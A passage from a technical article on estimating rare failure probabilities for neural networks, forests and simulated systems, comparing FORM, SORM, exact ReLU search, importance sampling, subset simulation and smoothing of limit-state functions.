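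Bai and colleagues call such an estimate "asymptotically optimal", meaning that ln E[Z²]/ln P approaches 2, the largest value possible because E[Z²] is never less than P². But this ratio ignores powers of γ, which can be large at the analyst's actual threshold, so an asymptotically optimal estimate can still need many runs. At the ten-input corner, the only dominating point is the corner itself, and a sample centred there fails only if all ten inputs land on the failure side, which happens on average once in 1,024 draws. A 10% relative error takes about 1.8 million runs at β = 4 and 78 million at β = 8, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 7 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10²⁴.

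The equal mixture can also waste samples. If one region is much farther away than another, it contributes almost nothing to P but receives just as many samples. Bai and colleagues note that better mixture weights might improve efficiency.

### From two inputs to a telescope classifier

In their first experiment, Bai and colleagues trained models with two inputs on 2,601 grid points labelled by a known formula. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the algorithm found one dominating point, (3.37, 2.61). For a forest of three trees with about 600 nodes each, it also found one, (3.05, 2.65). A second formula produced two separate failure regions, and the algorithm found two dominating points for each model.

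They compared the method with uniform sampling over a square that contained the important failures. As they reduced the input variance in the first problem, the relative error of a single run on the network rose from 2.5 to 10 with the dominating point, and from 5 to 55 with uniform sampling. With their 50,000 samples, the final values give errors of about 4% and 25% in the estimate of P. However, uniform sampling is easy to beat and would do much worse with more inputs.

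The more realistic test used data from a gamma-ray telescope. The classifier uses ten features of each image to distinguish those caused by gamma rays from those caused by cosmic rays. Bai and colleagues trained a forest of ten trees (85.6% accurate) and a network with two hidden layers of 20 units (87% accurate). They took one image that both models classified correctly, added normal noise to its features, and counted any change in the predicted class as a failure.

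The forest had 53 dominating points and the network had 217. The noise had the same variance in every feature, so changing that variance only rescales the distances, and one search was enough for every noise level tested. Sampling from the mixtures gave narrow confidence intervals at each level.

The network's 217 points are few compared with the 3.8 × 10¹¹ linear pieces that the bound from Serra and colleagues allows for a network of this size. But FORM and SORM would describe the failure set near only one of these points and ignore the rest, and importance sampling around u* would miss the same regions. The FORM value could be too low by a factor of up to 217 for the network and 53 for the forest. The actual factor depends on how much farther away the other points are, which an analyst cannot learn from u* alone. A classifier with 40 hidden units is tiny by current standards, so analysts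 should not assume by default that larger ones have a single design point.

### How the cost grows with the network

Bai and colleagues note that the mixed-integer quadratic programs used in exact search are NP-hard, so every known method takes a very long time on some of them. On their two-input networks, though, finding the first dominating point took between 0.2 and 0.44 seconds, with no clear increase as the network grew from 150 to 200 units.

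Image classifiers are harder because they have many more inputs. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, introduced GeoCert, an exact search for the nearest input that changes a network's classification. It starts in the linear piece containing the original image and lists the distance to each of the piece's faces. It then repeatedly takes the nearest face on the list. If that face is part of the classification boundary, the search ends. Otherwise GeoCert crosses into the neighbouring piece, where one ReLU unit has switched, and adds that piece's faces to the list. Everything closer than the current face has the original class, so the distance to that face is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and it rises until it is exact.

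GeoCert can skip many pieces if the analyst knows a limit K on how fast g changes with distance. Any point y is then at least g(y)/K from failure, so GeoCert can order the faces by the smallest value of ‖y‖ + g(y)/K on each face instead of the smallest ‖y‖.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert and integer programming on networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens in images of 784 pixels. On a network with two layers of 20 units, GeoCert took 22 seconds per image on average and integer programming took 6. On a network with layers of 10, 50 and 10 units, GeoCert took 4.8 seconds and integer programming took 4.0. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to running time. With three layers of 20 units, neither method finished within five minutes, although GeoCert had by then proved larger lower bounds.

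GeoCert's exact search found misclassified images that were on average 31.6% closer to the originals than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard gradient search. If a gradient search overestimated β to the same extent, a true β of 3 would become 4.4, and the FORM value would be more than 200 times too small.

More recent verifiers handle much larger networks by solving easier problems. According to *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), several advanced tools, including αβ-CROWN, are built on branch and bound. These tools usually prove that no input in a given region fails. To bound the failure probability instead, a verifier can divide the inputs into parts, compute lower and upper limits for each part, and add them up.

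*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the inputs by whether a chosen ReLU unit is on or off. In each part, it bounds g above and below by linear functions, so the upper and lower limits on the failure probability become probabilities of linear inequalities. It then splits the part with the widest gap between these limits. Once every unit in a part is fixed on or off, g is linear there and the gap is zero, so the procedure ends after finitely many splits.

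Their tests checked whether a classifier keeps its prediction with at least 95% probability when normal noise is added to its input. The table shows the share of cases that the better of their two versions settled within two minutes, alongside results for the method from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which divides the range of the inputs instead of switching units on and off.

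| Network | Inputs | Splitting on units | Splitting on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 256 units, handwritten digits | 784 | 100% | 33% |
| 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units, handwritten digits | 784 | 57% | 7% |
| 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 100% | 43% |
| 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 33% | 0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 48% | 92% |

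Networks with about 10,000 units can therefore be analyzed, but only for failure probabilities around 5%, which direct sampling can usually measure in a few thousand runs. Wang and Tsiotras also estimate the probability of each part by Monte Carlo, because exact calculation is slow with many inputs. Their results are therefore not strict proofs but hold with a statistical confidence level, which is above 99.99% in nearly all cases. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the total error in the limits would have to be below 10⁻⁶, which is much harder to achieve.

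Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, avoid sampling error by dividing the input space into boxes, whose probabilities under a normal distribution are easy to calculate. Their algorithm takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on sample points in it. It then splits the box using a regression tree fitted to these points, so that the smaller boxes follow the failure surface. A verifier marks each new box as entirely safe, entirely failing or undecided. The total probability of the failing boxes is a guaranteed lower bound on P. Adding the probability of the undecided boxes and of everything outside the starting region gives an upper bound.

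This was up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound on benchmarks that included ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller. Li and colleagues suggest starting from a region with a probability above 99.999%. The analyst would need a larger region for rarer failures, because an omitted probability of 10⁻⁵ would keep the upper bound on P at 10⁻⁵ or more. Boxes also fit a slanted surface poorly when there are many inputs.

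### The network and the system around it

These results all concern the network or forest alone. For the simulated car, an analyst could list every nearest combination of sensor errors that pushes the pedestrian detector's confidence below 0.5, but whether the car then hits the pedestrian also depends on its speed, its brakes and the detector's next few outputs. Bai and colleagues describe whole-system failure as a further function of the network's output, often random and with a different structure, and call the network's own failure probability a first step.

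The integer program grows quickly when it includes the rest of the system. A controller with 40 units that decides every 0.1 seconds makes 50 decisions in a five-second run, so the program needs 2,000 binary variables. Even then, the car's motion between decisions would have to be piecewise linear in the inputs.

An analyst can instead train a network to imitate the whole simulator and search that network exactly, but the result is exact only for the imitation. In the first two-input experiment, the formula behind the training data is known, and its nearest failure is at distance 4.15. The exact search gives 4.26 for the network and 4.04 for the forest, and the forest's nearest failure point is a safe input under the formula. With unit variance, the corresponding FORM failure probabilities are 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the formula, 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the network and 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the forest.

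## Importance sampling when some failure regions are unknown

An exact search can list every failure point that matters in a small network or forest. With a whole simulator, the analyst usually knows a few failure points but not whether there are others. Importance sampling around the known points can correct the FORM estimate, but only for failures that the sampled runs reach.

Suppose the samples come from a standard normal density centred at a. The result Z of one run is w(u) = exp(‖a‖²/2 − a·u) if the run fails and zero otherwise, so its mean is P. Averaging w² over the sampling density gives the same result as averaging w over the original density, so

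E[Z²] = ∫ exp(‖a‖²/2 − a·u) φ(u) du = exp(‖a‖²) · P(U − a fails),

where the integral covers the failure set. The last step uses exp(−a·u)φ(u) = exp(‖a‖²/2)φ(u + a). The precision of the estimate therefore depends on how often runs centred at the opposite point, −a, would fail. A 10% relative error takes 100·(E[Z²]/P² − 1) runs. The ratio E[Z²]/P² is the relative second moment, which for plain Monte Carlo is 1/P.

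### Correcting FORM at a corner

At the ten-input corner, the system fails only if every input reaches c = 1.265, and the FORM value is about 237,000 times too high. The design point is a = (c, …, c), with ‖a‖² = 16. Starting from −a, each input has to rise by 2c for the run to fail, so

E[Z²]/P² = exp(16) · Φ(−2c)¹⁰ / Φ(−c)²⁰ ≈ 18,000.

For plain Monte Carlo the figure is 7.5 × 10⁹, about 410,000 times as large. Importance sampling still takes 1.8 million runs to reach a 10% error, but its estimate is unbiased and gets closer to P as the analyst adds runs, while the FORM value stays wrong. Importance sampling works here because all the failures lie on the same side of the origin as the centre.

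### Missing half of the failures

Suppose a system with one input fails if u ≥ 3 or u ≤ −3, so that P = 2Φ(−3) = 0.0027. A search finds the point +3, and the analyst centres the samples there. Each sample then falls below −3 with probability Φ(−6), or about one in a billion. The chance of getting even one such sample in 1,000 is about one in a million.

In all other experiments, the average estimate is Φ(−3) = 0.00135, half the true probability. The weights on the right-hand side have a relative variance of 3.4 per run, so 1,000 runs give a relative standard error of 5.8%. The analyst would typically report 0.00135 ± 0.00008, which is 17 standard errors below the true value.

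The estimate is still unbiased, because the one experiment in a million that samples a failure on that side overestimates the probability by enough to offset the underestimates in the others. A failure at u = −3 has a weight of exp(13.5), or about 730,000, and the average weight of failures on that side is Φ(−3)/Φ(−6), or about 1.4 million. One failure of average weight in 1,000 runs would give an estimate of about 1,400, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

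The formula for E[Z²] includes these rare experiments. The opposite point, −3, lies on the edge of the missed region, where half of all samples would fail:

E[Z²]/P² = exp(9) · [Φ(−6) + Φ(0)] / (2Φ(−3))² ≈ 5.6 × 10⁸.

The term Φ(−6) comes from failures on the right, and Φ(0) = ½ comes from failures on the left. For plain Monte Carlo, the ratio is only 370. A true relative error of 10% would therefore take 56 billion runs with importance sampling at this centre, compared with 37,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

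### Why the usual diagnostics give no warning

Unless a sample falls below −3, the data are the same as those from a system that fails only at u ≥ 3, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two systems.

This applies to the observed variance, which the analyst computes from the same weights as the estimate. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that approximating the variance is usually a harder problem than the original one. It also applies to the effective sample size,

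ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which equals the number of samples if their weights are all equal and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. For 1,000 runs centred at +3, the weights of the failing runs give an ESS of about 228, whether or not the region below −3 exists. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show that the derivation of this formula rests on so many assumptions that it's hard to call the result even a reasonable approximation.

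A sampler can get a higher effective sample size (ESS) by covering less of the target distribution. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes a target made of eight well-separated groups in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced one group exactly had an ESS of 98% to 99.6% of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. Trained neural samplers that covered two of the eight groups reached 91% to 96% while missing 78% to 87%. The ESS was high because each sampler closely fitted the part of the target it covered, which made the weights almost constant.

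Another common check uses the largest weights to estimate how heavy the tail of their distribution is. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) explains that this check is local too. If the samples cover only one of two separate groups, the weights are constant and the check gives a perfect result. The paper suggests starting the fit from several widely spread points. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) proposes counting how many of the sampling densities in a mixture are effectively distinct. This detects when several centres fall in one region, but it misses regions without a centre.

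He, Ding and colleagues (2020) warn that importance sampling of black-box learned systems can underestimate P without any diagnostic detecting the error. They therefore designed their method, Deep-PrAE, to give bounds on P with statistical guarantees.

### When unlikely failures dominate the variance

The example with two regions belongs to a known class. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, studied estimators that concentrate on the most likely way for a rare event to occur, as a density centred on u* does. They gave examples in which the event can happen in more than one way and the estimator's variance falls more slowly than that of plain simulation, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite.

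A simple example reproduces the growth. If the system fails at u ≥ b or u ≤ −b and the samples are centred at b, E[Z²] is about exp(b²)/2, or about 4,100 for b = 3 and 4.4 million for b = 4. By comparison, the variance of one plain Monte Carlo run never exceeds ¼.

A missed region can make the variance very large even if it contributes little to P. Suppose the system fails at u ≥ 3 or u ≤ −4. The left-hand region now contributes only 2.3% of P, but the relative second moment rises to 6.7 × 10⁸, because a normal variable centred at −3 falls below −4 in 16% of cases. Nearly every experiment will miss this region, and the estimates from those experiments will be only about 2% too low on average. A very large true variance therefore doesn't show that the typical estimate is bad. The analyst needs to know how much of P lies in regions the samples don't reach.

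Most research tries to control the relative variance, but a sampling density that does so is hard to construct. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, therefore analyse how estimators behave when the density is not optimal.

### Adversarial attacks as the search

Image classifiers have so many inputs that finding even one good centre is difficult. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks, which search for adversarial examples. When the input noise is normal, the smallest change that causes an error moves the input to the design point, so the attack replaces the HL–RF search. Importance sampling then concentrates on the vulnerable inputs that the attack finds.

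They compared the method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which starts with a broad density and repeatedly refits it to the samples closest to failure. Their method accurately estimated the reliability of various models on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. They acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet pictures.

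The efficiency of importance sampling depends on how close the attack gets to u*. Suppose the failure region is a half-space with β = 3, and the attack returns a point a on the failure surface, t units to the side of u*. Then ‖a‖² = 9 + t², while the probability in the formula stays at Φ(−6), so the sideways error multiplies E[Z²] by exp(t²), which is 2.7 at t = 1. Once t exceeds about 2.3, plain Monte Carlo needs fewer runs than importance sampling.

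Real attacks can miss by more than that. GeoCert's comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack suggests that an attack may return a failure point at distance 4.4 when the nearest one is at 3. On a flat surface, t is then 3.2, and reaching a 10% error takes about 12 million runs instead of 340. Most smaller experiments would give too low an estimate, even though there is only one failure region and the centre lies on its edge.

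Small errors in each input also add up, which may partly explain the trouble with ImageNet. If the attack is off by 0.02 in every sideways direction, t² is about 0.0004n. Then exp(t²) is 1.4 for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, 3.4 for the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image, and about 10²⁶ for the 150,528 of a typical ImageNet image. It is therefore worth using many extra runs to keep shortening the attack's change after it first succeeds.

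Tit and Furon's paper has had few direct follow-ups. A university repository showed no Scopus citations for it in early 2026. Tit's thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), also discusses how hard it is to apply traditional reliability methods to the large inputs typical of deep learning.

Researchers have separately applied similar ideas to language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested four methods on eight input distributions with known answers, and the two based on importance sampling did best. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), these two methods choose their sampling densities with gradients and Markov chain Monte Carlo. The 2026 paper also describes a method that changes a model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common. This method needed 10 to 20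 times fewer samples at probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

### Safeguards and their costs

The table compares sampling densities for the system that fails at u ≥ 3 or u ≤ −3. The last column gives the chance that 1,000 runs include at least one failure at u ≤ −3.

| Sampling density | Relative second moment | Runs for a 10% error | Chance of reaching the left-hand region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original density | 370 | 37,000 | 74% |
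| Centred at +3 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 56 billion | 0.0001% |
| 90% centred at +3, 10% original | 1,850 | 185,000 | 13% |
| Centred at 0, standard deviation 2 | 15 | 1,400 | Almost 100% |
| Half centred at +3, half at −3 | 4.4 | 340 | Almost 100% |

If a fraction α of the samples comes from the original density, no weight can exceed 1/α, so the relative second moment is at most 1/α times that of plain Monte Carlo. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture because bounded weights allow guarantees for a finite number of samples.

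If no failure region has been missed, setting α = 0.1 takes a tenth of the samples from the other density and raises the standard error by only about 5%. But the mixture is slow to find a missed region. With 1,000 runs, 87% of experiments still miss the left-hand side and give an estimate of about half of P. If a single run does fail there, its weight of 10 raises the estimate from about 0.00135 to 0.011, four times the true value. The analyst should then treat that failure as a new centre and sample again, because raising α to one half would still require as many runs as plain Monte Carlo.

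Mixing also protects against a density that is too narrow. At the ten-input corner, the failures have a variance of 0.17 in each input. When a cross-entropy method fits a normal density to them, about a quarter of its samples fail, instead of one in 1,024. However, E[Z²] is infinite, as it is for any normal density with a variance below ½ in a direction where failures extend without limit. Mixing in a small share of the original density makes it finite.

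**Wider densities.** Doubling the standard deviation works very well with one input, as the table shows. But every further input that has no effect on failure multiplies the relative second moment by

σ²/√(2σ² − 1),

which is 1.51 for σ = 2. With ten inputs, a 10% error takes 62,000 runs, more than plain Monte Carlo. With 100 inputs, the relative second moment is about 9 × 10¹⁸.

A less drastic option is a density with a heavier tail, which places a few samples far from its center. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests this on a system with two inputs and three failure regions. A method with a light-tailed density missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The heavy-tailed version also needed fewer iterations to approach the failures.

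**Several centres.** With a centre in each region, the two-sided system is as easy to sample as a half-space. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, responded to Glasserman and Wang's examples with mixtures of this kind and proved them asymptotically optimal. An unnecessary centre does less harm than a missing one, so it is safer to keep a centre when in doubt. If only one of ten equally weighted centres matters, reaching a 10% error at β = 3 takes about 4,300 runs instead of 340.

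**Independent searches.** More searches can supply more centres, and each takes 10 to 100 runs if gradients work. The analyst can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge whether to continue. It estimates the chance that the next search finds a new point as roughly the number of points found exactly once, divided by the number of searches. If 60 searches find five points and two of them only once, that chance is about 3%. However, it may have little to do with how much failure probability lies around the points not yet found. Searches of different kinds help more than repeats of one kind, because they are less likely to miss the same regions.

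**Plain Monte Carlo** is the only one of these safeguards that bounds the missed probability without assumptions about the shape of the failure set. The analyst divides the failures into those closer to the centre a than to the origin, and the rest. Failures in the first group have weights of at most 1, so importance sampling estimates their probability at least as precisely as the same number of plain runs would. Plain runs cover the second group. If M plain runs contain no failure from that group, its probability is below about 3/M with 95% confidence, and the analyst can add this bound to the importance sampling estimate.

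In the two-sided system, 2,200 plain runs have a 95% chance of hitting the left-hand region. Showing that a missed region adds less than 10% to a known probability P takes about 30/P runs, about a third of the 100/P needed to estimate P directly. For P = 10⁻⁶, 30/P is 30 million runs, so the analyst usually has to accept a weaker limit for very rare failures.

Doubling the spread of the draws reduces the number needed to look for missed regions. About 44 such draws give a 95% chance of hitting a half-space at distance 3, but they don't give a limit for failure regions of other shapes. With 100 inputs, ordinary draws lie about 10 units from the origin and doubled draws about 20, so doubled draws would almost never hit a small pocket of failures at distance 10.

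### Methods for several separate regions

Recent methods search for separate failure regions as part of the sampling. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) borrows niching from evolutionary algorithms, where it keeps a population from gathering around a single solution. The method first collects samples in the important failure regions and then fits a mixture density to them. The Markov chains that generate these samples may move poorly between regions, so the share of samples in a region can fail to match its relative probability. A further step corrects the mixture weights for this.

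*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) uses a mixture of normalizing flows, which are neural networks that reshape a normal density into a more complicated one with a known formula. A penalty pushes the components apart, and a broad extra density improves coverage early on. The analyst doesn't have to supply any failures or the number of regions in advance. However, a smooth stand-in for the failure event guides training, so a plateau in g could still leave training without a direction to follow.

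*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) changes how subset simulation selects its samples. The standard method keeps the fraction ρ of samples with the lowest g, uses Markov chains to generate new ones from them, and repeats until the threshold on g reaches zero. If g falls fastest towards an unimportant failure region, all the samples gather there.

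The method divides the space into cones that start at the origin and gives each cone its own thresholds. At every stage, it keeps roughly the best fraction ρ of the samples within each cone, so samples from one cone cannot replace all those from another. When a cone's threshold reaches zero, the method estimates the failure probability in that cone and stops exploring it. A cone that has not reached failure after t stages can contribute at most about its original probability times ρᵗ. The calculation ends when these limits add up to less than 0.1% of the failure probability already found.

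The first test is a piecewise linear function of two inputs, with kinks like those of a ReLU network. Failure occurs when u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5, and the first region accounts for nearly all of the failure probability, P = 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. Near the origin, however, g falls much faster towards the second region. Kanjilal and Bect ran each method 10,000 times and measured the typical error on a logarithmic scale. The table converts this error to a factor.

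| Method | Samples per stage | Average runs | Mean estimate | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard subset simulation | 500 | 4,527 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 78 |
| Two cones, one region in each | 500 | 4,816 | 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 |
| Two cones, badly placed | 500 | 5,093 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 76 |
| Standard subset simulation | 4,000 | 29,347 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| Two cones, one region in each | 4,000 | 37,845 | 3.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |

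The mean of the standard method's estimates is almost exactly right, but most of them are far too low. A few very high estimates offset these, much as in the two-sided example. An analyst who runs the method once will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

With 4,000 samples per stage, the well-placed cones gave a relative standard deviation of 0.40. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 196,000 runs to match this, roughly five times as many as the cones used. The standard method gave a relative standard deviation of 0.92, hardly better than plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs.

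The badly placed cones split the plane into left and right halves. The right half contains the main failure region and half of the less important one, so the samples there gather in the wrong place, as before. The improvement therefore depends on knowing roughly where the failure regions are, which the analyst is still trying to find out.

In the second test, g = 12 − |u₁u₂| has four equally important failure regions, one in each quadrant. Standard subset simulation left some of them unexplored but still estimated P well, because g behaves identically in every quadrant and samples from one give the right conditional probabilities for all. With 2,000 samples per stage, the typical error factor was 1.7 for both the standard method and four cones, and 1.8 for eight cones. But eight cones had a relative standard deviation of 1.36, compared with 0.86 for the standard method, because each cone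 had fewer samples for setting its thresholds. The advantage of using cones is that they show how much each region contributes.

Kanjilal and Bect point out that using one cone for each combination of positive and negative inputs becomes impractical as inputs are added. Ten inputs give 1,024 cones, and 100 samples in each would take about 100,000 runs per stage. They suggest placing the cones by expert knowledge, or starting with one cone and splitting it when the samples form separate clusters. Clustering can only separate regions that some samples have already approached, so an analyst would still need the plain Monte Carlo run to limit how much failure probability could remain unseen.

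## Replacing the limit state with a smoother one

A search for one design point or several sampling centres needs a g that falls towards the failures. If the original g doesn't, the analyst can replace it. Some replacements change the values of g but keep the same set of failures. Others round off corners or blur the boundary, which slightly changes the set of failures and its probability.

### A graded margin instead of a flag

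For the simulated car, replacing a pass-or-fail flag with the smallest gap minus half a metre removes the plateau and leaves P, u* and β unchanged. The smallest gap is continuous as long as the paths of the car and the pedestrian are. If a change in the inputs alters the gap by at most ε at every moment, it alters the smallest gap by at most ε. Only kinks remain, where the moment of closest approach switches from one time to another.

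A more elaborate margin can reintroduce jumps. Suppose the analyst wants fast near misses to score lower, and divides the margin by 1 plus the car's speed at the moment of closest approach. In one run the gap dips to 0.9 metres twice, first at 8 metres per second and later at 1 metre per second, and the margin is 0.4 each time. If the first dip is slightly deeper, g is 0.4/9 = 0.044, and if the second is, g is 0.4/2 = 0.2. A tiny change in the inputs can make g jump between these values, although neither run is close to failing. Computing the whole score at every moment and then taking the smallest value removes this jump, because the smallest value is 0.044 in both cases.

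Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, has a similar defect. It grows without limit as the closing speed falls to zero and has no sensible value once the car and the pedestrian move apart. Its reciprocal passes smoothly through zero as the closing speed changes sign.

The smallest gap can still jump where the car's path does, for example when the controller brakes one decision later.

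### Rounding kinks with a log-sum-exp

Many kinks come from taking the largest of several numbers x₁, …, xₙ. A smooth replacement is

L_t = (1/t) · log(exp(t·x₁) + … + exp(t·xₙ)),

where log is the natural logarithm and a larger t gives a sharper bend. To bound the error, let M be the largest of the numbers. The sum contains exp(tM), and none of its n terms is larger, so it lies between exp(tM) and n·exp(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

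M ≤ L_t ≤ M + (log n)/t.

The error is therefore at most (log n)/t, and it reaches this limit when all the numbers are equal.

For a ReLU unit with input z, the smooth version is (1/t)·log(1 + exp(tz)). *Risk-averse optimization under distributional uncertainty with Rockafellian relaxation* (2026) traces this smoothing to work by Chen and Mangasarian in 1995. In the two-unit network g = 3 − max(0, u₁) − max(0, u₂), the smoothing gives the search a slope at the origin. With t = 10, HL–RF moves from the origin to (2.86, 2.86) and then to the design point, (1.5, 1.5). But the slope on the plateau is still very small. At (−1, −1) the gradient has length 0.00006, so the first step from there is about 47,000 units long.

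Rounding also moves the failure surface. The corner system g = 2 − min(u₁, u₂) is the larger of 2 − u₁ and 2 − u₂, so smoothing raises g and shrinks the failure set. With g_t as the smoothed function, the error bound gives limits on both sides:

P(g_t ≤ 0) ≤ P ≤ P(g_t ≤ (log n)/t).

These limits can differ widely for rare failures. At β = 4, moving a flat surface by 0.023 changes its probability by 10%. If g has slope 1, keeping the shift to 0.023 requires a t of about 30 for two terms and 300 for a thousand. In a deep network, later weights can also enlarge the errors of individual units.

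However, a large t makes the search harder. Near a design point where the surface has curvature κ, the gradient at a point a small distance q to the side is tilted by about κq. HL–RF moves to distance β along that tilted direction, so the new sideways error is −βκq, and full steps diverge if βκ exceeds 1. For the smoothed corner, κ = t/√2 and βκ = 2t + 0.69. At t = 5, each full step multiplies a small error by almost 11, and only steps shorter than about a sixth of the full length converge. Step control is therefore still needed at a corner, although smoothing makes it effective there.

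### One steel frame, with and without the kink

Barbato and Conte modelled their three-storey steel frame with both a kinked and a smooth model of the steel. In the kinked model, stiffness drops to a tenth of its original value when the steel yields. The smooth Menegotto–Pinto model replaces the kink with a curve whose sharpness depends on a parameter R. At the yield point, the curve lies 3% below the kink for R = 20, a typical value for structural steel, and 0.8% below it for R = 80.

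They first loaded the frame slowly back and forth and computed the gradients of the roof displacement with respect to yield strength and load. With the kinked steel, these gradients jumped whenever a storey began to yield. With either smooth steel, they were continuous. The displacements for R = 80 were nearly the same as for the kinked steel, so the kink that made the gradients jump had little effect on the displacements themselves.

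For the FORM search, the load and the yield strength were independent normal inputs, and failure meant a roof displacement above 42.5 millimetres. This limit is unrealistically low, but it puts the design point of the kinked model exactly on a kink. HL–RF with step control began to cycle through three points after about ten iterations, and two general-purpose optimisers had the same difficulty. All three algorithms found the design point when the steel model was smooth.

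| Steel model | β | Failure probability | HL–RF iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked, exact solution | −1.294 | 0.910 | Did not converge |
| Smooth, R = 20, FORM | −1.442 | 0.925 | 7 |
| Smooth, R = 80, FORM | −1.322 | 0.907 | 11 |

Here β is negative because the origin lies in the failure region. The frame stays safe in 9.0% of cases with the kinked steel and in 7.5% with R = 20, a drop of about a sixth, although the failure probabilities look close.

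Barbato and Conte also proved a sufficient condition for continuous gradients under slow loading. It has four parts:

- Each material law relates a single stress to a single strain.
- Every branch of the law has a Taylor series at each of its points.
- The law is continuously differentiable in the uncertain parameter θ.
- The loads vary continuously during loading and are continuously differentiable in θ.

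The proof starts from equilibrium, where the internal forces R equal the loads F. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

K · ∂d/∂θ = ∂F/∂θ − ∂R/∂θ,

where d is the displacement, K is the current stiffness, and the last term holds d fixed. If everything else in this equation is continuous, so is ∂d/∂θ. When the load reverses, K jumps, but ∂R/∂θ jumps by an amount that exactly compensates, because unloading starts on the same smooth branch. At a kink the steel moves to a different branch, and the compensation fails.

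The theorem does not extend to dynamic loading. In an earthquake simulation with a time step of 0.02 seconds, the gradients jumped as the yield strength varied, even with the smooth steel model. At 0.001 seconds, these jumps were too small to see. Shorter steps seem to make them smaller but more numerous. With the kinked steel model, the jumps caused by yielding remain at any step size.

In the dynamic case, HL–RF again failed with the kinked steel model and worked with the smooth one. But the estimated rate at which the roof passed a given displacement depended heavily on the sharpness of the bend, rising from 21 per second for R = 20 to 58 per second for R = 80.

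For steel, the smooth curve may be the more accurate model, since it agrees well with tests on reinforcing bars. This justification doesn't apply to smoothing a ReLU network, because the kinks are part of the system that will be used.

### SORM at a rounded corner

Rounding gives a corner a curvature, so SORM will return a number there, but that number depends on the rounding. *Smoothing Newton Methods for Evolving Piecewise Smooth Systems Arising from Parabolic PDEs* (2025) rounds kinks by joining the tangent lines on either side with a circular arc. Suppose the analyst does the same to the failure surface at the corner (2, 2), using an arc of radius r. The nearest failure point moves from distance 2.83 to

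β_r = 2.83 + 0.41r,

and the curvature there is 1/r. The SORM factor is therefore

(1 + β_r/r)^(−1/2) ≈ √(r/β) for small r,

which tends to zero as r shrinks.

The true probability hardly changes. The arc cuts off a sliver of area (1 − π/4)r², or about 0.21r². The density in the sliver is highest at the corner, so its probability is at most 0.0006r², compared with 0.00052 for the whole quadrant. At r = 0.1 the loss is about 1%.

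| Radius r | True probability after rounding | FORM | SORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

At r = 1, SORM is accurate for the rounded system, but the rounding has removed half of the failure probability. At r = 0.001, the rounded system is almost identical to the original, but SORM's estimate is too low by a factor of 12. The highest estimate at any radius is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the analyst can get any value between zero and that maximum by choosing r.

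The log-sum-exp has the same effect, with r = √2/t. The effect is worse with more inputs. If a sphere of radius r rounds the ten-input corner, the surface has nine curvatures of 1/r, and each tenfold reduction in r eventually divides the SORM factor by about 32,000.

### Steering with the smooth version and counting with the original

The dependence on r or t is harmless if the analyst uses the smooth function only to decide where to sample, and the original to decide which samples fail. Suppose the analyst smooths the corner system with a log-sum-exp, finds the design point of the smooth version and centres importance sampling there. The FORM values differ by a factor of almost three, from 0.00045 for t = 2 to 0.00124 for t = 5. But importance sampling that counts failures of the original system is unbiased for either t. It needs about 980 runs for a 10% error with t = 2, and 970 with t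 = 5. Centring on the exact corner would need about 1,020, because fewer samples would fail.

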